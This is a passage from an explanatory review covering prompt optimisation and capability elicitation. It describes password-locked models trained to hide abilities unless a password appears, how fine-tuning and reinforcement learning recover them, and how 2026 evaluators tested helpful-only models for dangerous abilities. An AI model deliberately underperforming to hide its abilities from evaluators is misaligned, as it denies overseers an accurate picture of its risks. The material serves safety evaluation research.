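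Adding more training problems made it harder to find a good prompt for the AIME. A prompt that helped with one problem often hurt on another, so all the prompts had similar average scores over 30 problems. Gao and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of problems on which the prompts' scores differed most, after subtracting the estimated effect of chance, and trained a prompt-writing model on one pair at a time. The best prompt raised accuracy from 47.0% to 54.0% on the 2025 AIME and from 54.4% to 62.2% on the 2026 AIME. Another pair gave a gain of only 3 points on each exam, and training on a single problem gave little or no gain, so the method depends heavily on the choice of problems. On instruction following, where a good prompt helps with most questions, training on fewer questions made the result worse.

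The best AIME prompt the search found was an elaborate form of "Let's think step by step", with instructions for the model to think aloud in plain text and include its doubts, dead ends and backtracking. GEPA's prompt instead contained facts about a particular kind of geometry problem, which seem to have come from the training set.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, found the same tendency in other optimisers. Early revisions add useful general guidance, and later ones add details that fit only a few cases. Their method has a language model shorten the prompt to its main ideas whenever several revisions in a row have failed. In one run on judging whether one text supports another, three revisions raised the validation score from 89.3% to 94.6%, and two more detailed ones lowered it. A shortened version kept the 94.6% score and led to a prompt that scored 96.4%. The scores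 move in steps of 1.8 points, probably one example each, so this run illustrates the method but is weak evidence that it works.

### Using the prompt with another model

A prompt is easy to reuse with another model, while a weight change works only in the model it was made for. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over the six tasks from 53.0% to 62.0%. Prompts that GEPA optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2%, so the Qwen3-8B prompts achieved about three-quarters of that gain. Gao and colleagues' best prompt also helped a larger Qwen model.

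Later tests with more models are less encouraging. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised a prompt for each of 11 models on difficult questions about whether one text follows from another, then tried each prompt on all the other models. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which uses chess puzzles, moving a prompt to another model helped in 31 of 49 cases, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two. *APO-DD* (2026) found that some prompts for separating interleaved conversations improved Qwen3.5-9B's results, but Gemma-4-12B did worse with them than with the starting prompt.

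Occasionally, a prompt written for one model greatly lowers another model's score. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) optimised prompts for correcting grammar. One written for a Gemini model raised a Claude model's score from 57.6 to 58.4 out of 100, but cut Qwen3-8B's from 50.7 to 23.6 because Qwen3-8B missed most of the errors. A prompt optimised for Qwen3-8B raised its score to 52.3.

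These results make sense if an optimised prompt mixes information about the task with corrections for one model's habits. For example, advice to search for the missing document can help any model that tends to repeat the question, but a warning against overcorrecting may harm a model that already corrects too little.

The same mixture limits transfer to other tasks. Advice on search queries doesn't help with algebra, but an instruction to reason at length can help with many kinds of problems if the model doesn't already do so.

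### Training a model to write prompts

Reinforcement learning can also train one model to write prompts for a second model, which answers the questions and stays fixed. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trains Qwen3.5-9B this way. Qwen3.5-9B reads ten of the second model's attempts, each marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt for the whole task. Its reward is the second model's accuracy on those ten questions with the new prompt.

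They trained the writer separately for each task. Like Gao and colleagues, they used only questions where the choice of prompt made a difference, which removed up to half of the data on some tasks. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with each kind of prompt.

| Who wrote the prompt | Logic puzzles (Enigmata) | Hard reasoning (BBEH) | Block stacking (PlanBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
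| Plain starting prompt | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |

The trained writer also beat GEPA on the first two tasks, but GEPA did better on block stacking, with 50.8%. On a logic test that the writer had not trained on, the starting prompt scored 48.4%, the writer's prompts 53% to 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts 59.6% and GEPA's 65.5%. GEPA had an advantage because it searched on that test's own practice questions. So the writer learned something general about prompting, but searching on the task itself raised the score far more.

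Its skill was also partly specific to the model it had practised on. On the logic puzzles, its prompts raised the larger gpt-oss-120b's score by an average of 12.3 points, but they raised GPT-5 nano's by 1.2 and lowered three other models' scores by 1.7 to 3.4.

The large gains for gpt-oss-20b may come mainly from longer reasoning rather than clever advice in the prompts. Singhal and colleagues ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting and chose tasks on which a higher setting helps a lot. One prompt from the trained writer includes instructions not to guess and to work through every step. If so, a higher reasoning setting might produce much the same gains without any training.

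## Recovering abilities hidden on purpose

A model can look almost incapable of a task until someone finds a better prompt, as gpt-oss-20b's block-stacking scores showed. This is a problem for people who test new models for dangerous abilities. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the method failed to elicit it, and with an ordinary model nobody knows which.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide abilities they were known to have, then measured how much of those abilities fine-tuning could recover.

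### Models with a known answer

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. By this definition, it is very hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might work.

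The team fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, while an evaluator who didn't know the password would measure only the score without it. The team then tried to raise the lower score to the higher one without using the password, and tested the result on held-out problems.

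Suppose a model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, and fine-tuning raises the score without it to 46%. The training has then recovered 36 of the 40 missing points, or 90% of the hidden performance. (These numbers are invented.)

### How many demonstrations it took

Supervised fine-tuning on good solutions worked quickly on three of the four main tasks.

| Task | Source of the good answers | Demonstrations needed | Final score |
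|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | GPT-4 | often one | close to the score with the password |
| Competition mathematics, with written steps | GPT-4 | often one | close to the score with the password |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | reference explanations | a few | clearly below it |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU), answered directly | correct answers | a few hundred | close to it |

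Greenblatt and colleagues trained on each small set many times. On the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations gave little improvement over four. They suggest that the multiple-choice exam needed more demonstrations because a single letter carries less information than a complete solution and is easier to memorise. A model can memorise a few letters and still answer other questions badly.

The result for explaining faulty programs shows that the model must be able to imitate the demonstrations. The hidden ability on this task came from a model that had improved by training repeatedly on comparisons between its own answers. That model explained faults better than models that had only imitated the reference explanations. When the team used its answers as demonstrations, the gap largely closed.

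Poor demonstrations recovered less of the hidden ability, however many were used. After fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. They probably did better than Llama 7B because it is hard to train one model to copy all of another's mistakes. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the limited recovery from poor demonstrations weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

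As a check, the researchers also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weak model these had been imitating. This should have changed nothing, but accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the recovery therefore comes from further training disturbing the lock, regardless of the training data, but this effect was much too small to explain the main results.

These experiments support using fine-tuning as a further check when prompts have failed, but they don't rank it against few-shot prompting. Every exam prompt already contained one correctly solved example, and the researchers had trained the model to answer badly despite it. They had made no special effort to make the models resist cleverer prompts, so they consider the models a poor test of prompting.

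### From one subject to the others

Evaluators may have good demonstrations for only some of the questions they care about. To simulate this, the team fine-tuned the model on 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, one level of difficulty or one group of exam subjects, then tested it on every branch, level or group. In mathematics, this worked as well as training on a mixture. On the exam, it usually worked nearly as well, though the result varied with the subject. In a model that hid both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also restored the other.

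The same thing happened when each subject had its own password, although those models hid their abilities less completely to begin with. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that "give correct answers" is simpler for a model than "give correct answers in biology", even after training meant to keep the subjects apart.

The locking also spread between subjects. When the team left one category out, the model still answered badly in that category, and demonstrations from it unlocked the model no faster than demonstrations from other categories.

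### Grading answers without demonstrations

Reinforcement learning can train a model even when nobody can write a good answer, as long as a program or a person can grade the model's attempts. One experiment used a simple version called expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 640 answers, software picked the best 64, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those.

Whether this works depends on how often the locked model gets an answer right by luck. If it succeeds 10% of the time, a round yields about 64 right answers, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, the set contains about six right answers and 58 wrong ones, so right answers are still ten times as common as in the model's ordinary output. At one in 10,000, about 94% of rounds contain no right answer.

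On writing programs and explaining faults, expert iteration and a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers both recovered most of the hidden performance, provided that the weak model the locked one imitated was good enough. Recovery was worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at it. When the visible behaviour was a stream of random tokens, reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce. Fine-tuning first on demonstrations of middling quality often let reinforcement learning reach high accuracy in fewer steps.

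### Why the gains count as elicitation

Researchers still argue over whether reinforcement learning on ordinary models elicits reasoning or teaches it. The password-locked models, however, already had the ability before the recovery began, since the same weights scored well with the password.

The size and content of the training data also suggest that the models already had these abilities. One solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, and solutions to algebra problems can't teach it to write code. The models trained on Llama 7B's demonstrations did better than Llama 7B, so the extra accuracy can't have come from the demonstrations. The few hundred exam answers are slightly weaker evidence because they might teach a model something about the exam, although the test used different questions.

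Elicitation also explains why the training transferred so easily. A locked model only has to stop imitating a weaker one, and that helps in every subject where it was imitating. In Hüyük and colleagues' causal puzzles, by contrast, the model had to learn something new for each relation, so practice on one often didn't help with another.

### Planted and natural failures

Ordinary models fail to show their abilities for less clear-cut reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A badly formatted prompt can also hide an ability, as it probably did in Ge and colleagues' tests of reasoning models. *The Elicitation Game*, which also tests recovery methods on models with password-protected abilities, reports that people have brought out latent abilities in many models, sometimes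 long after release.

Abilities hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than those behind failures like these. Roger and Greenblatt stress in *Stress testing capability elicitation by training*, a commentary on their own paper, that a locked model has already trained on many good answers to the same kind of question, each with the password. A small change in the weights is therefore enough to bring out good answers. A model that wasn't trained to hide anything may know everything a task requires but never have combined it, and one demonstration might then do little.

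Some evidence on this comes from small transformers that the team trained from scratch on a toy task, applying a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. The team trained some models on the task first and then trained them to hide the ability. Others were trained on the locked behaviour from the start, and unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations, though still a small number. Both groups' training data included good answers with the password, so the experiment doesn't cover a model trained without any.

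Reinforcement learning may also look better here than it would elsewhere. The weak model had learned to imitate good answers, so it always attempted the task and sometimes succeeded. A model that was not trained to hide its abilities might not attempt the task in a useful form.

The experiments also test only for abilities that some prompt could bring out. A user with access to the weights can train the model as well, and a user with a search engine or other tools can make up for what the model lacks. An evaluator therefore has to decide which kind of user the test should represent.

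### Measuring the gain in training compute

How much an evaluator could miss by leaving out a method depends on how much the method adds. Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing this across tests, because ten points may be easy to gain on one and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose converting each gain into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the help of a method, and it would take compute C′ to train a model that reaches that score without it, then

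compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

The estimates in the table were calculated from published scores, without new experiments. For example, all sizes of GPT-3 trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, the model with 6.7 billion parameters did better with solved examples in its prompt than the one with 175 billion did without any. Few-shot prompting therefore improved the smaller model's score more than using 175 / 6.7, or about 26, times the training compute did.

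| Method | Large gain | Smaller gain | One-time cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | over 26 (SuperGLUE) | about 2 (two question-answering tests) | none | about 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | over 67 (joining letters from words) | about 9 (GSM8K) | none | up to 10 times |
| Fine-tuning on scientific and mathematical text | over 67 (MATH) | about 5 (GSM8K) | about 10% of pre-training | unchanged |

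The fine-tuning in the last row was unusually expensive. Most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues examined cost less than 1% of pre-training.

A comparison between two models usually gives only a lower bound. For some point estimates, they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If r times the compute adds G points and the method adds g points, the gain is

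r^(g/G).

In one case, using about 200 times the compute raised accuracy on mathematics from 52% to 72%. A better way of training the model that chose among candidate solutions added 8 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, that gain is equivalent to using about 8 times the compute (200^(8/20)).

The unit becomes unreliable where extra compute hardly helps. If the same 200-fold increase had added 10 points instead of 20, those 8 points would have counted as a gain of about 69. Davidson and colleagues' estimates include a gain of 1,200,000 for fine-tuning and majority voting on MATH, and they call some of these figures implausible. The chain-of-thought estimates are probably also too high, because the largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with data from newer models.

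Even so, the rough size of the gain matters to an evaluator. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same measure to OpenAI's o1 and other early reasoning models, and estimates a roughly tenfold gain on three tests of science and mathematics. A test that omitted such a method could make a model look as though it had received far less training.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that evaluators testing for dangerous abilities should use the best methods available and treat the result as a lower bound, since someone may find a better method after release. They recommend a safety buffer, meaning that a developer adds protections before the model reaches the level that would cause concern. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts and a threshold as reached if it passed half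 of the tasks.

### What evaluators did in 2026

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may score low on a dangerous task that it is able to do. To distinguish refusal from inability, Anthropic also tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual safeguards. The system card released with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 describes a simulated covert influence campaign. The fully trained model refused to take part, so its result didn't show what it could do. The helpful-only version took part but still fell well short of running such an operation by itself.

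Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports the same kind of test. The helpful-only version did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic describes using a wider range of methods on Mythos 5.1 itself in a system card from the same month. To assess chemical and biological risks, it tested several versions of the model from different stages of training. Experts generally worked with a helpful-only version that could reason at length, search the web and use research tools. Anthropic also ran automated tests and had outside evaluators examine the model.

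Anthropic set two thresholds for these risks. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training with known weapons. The company says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached this level, and treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. A model reaches the higher threshold if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. No expert had rated any model at the level of a world-leading specialist.

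This is better evidence than a low score alone, because it shows what went wrong when skilled people were trying to get good work out of the model. But some of the weaknesses could be failures of elicitation. Mythos 5.1 tended to produce optimistic plans that played down practical obstacles, then readily revised them when a user objected, so it may have been capable of better plans than it first gave. Anthropic's own scientists also found that they needed their expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers, so the result depends on the questioner's expertise.

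The helpful-only version came from an earlier stage of training, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

The card's list of methods for these risks doesn't include fine-tuning on demonstrations of the tested tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning on even a few demonstrations could be a useful extra check. For the higher threshold, though, good demonstrations would have to come from the same scarce specialists, and weaker demonstrations might leave much of an ability hidden.

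METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used evidence beyond its own tests when it assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. Anthropic gave it API access to the model before release, answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for interview. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It thought full automation was unlikely but said it was uncertain.

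A developer's staff can report abilities that a short test misses, because they use the model on far more tasks and with far more prompts than an outside evaluator can try. Relying on their reports requires trust in the developer. METR refers readers to a separate assessment, which it completed later with much more internal information, for its broader view of how far AI was automating research at Anthropic.
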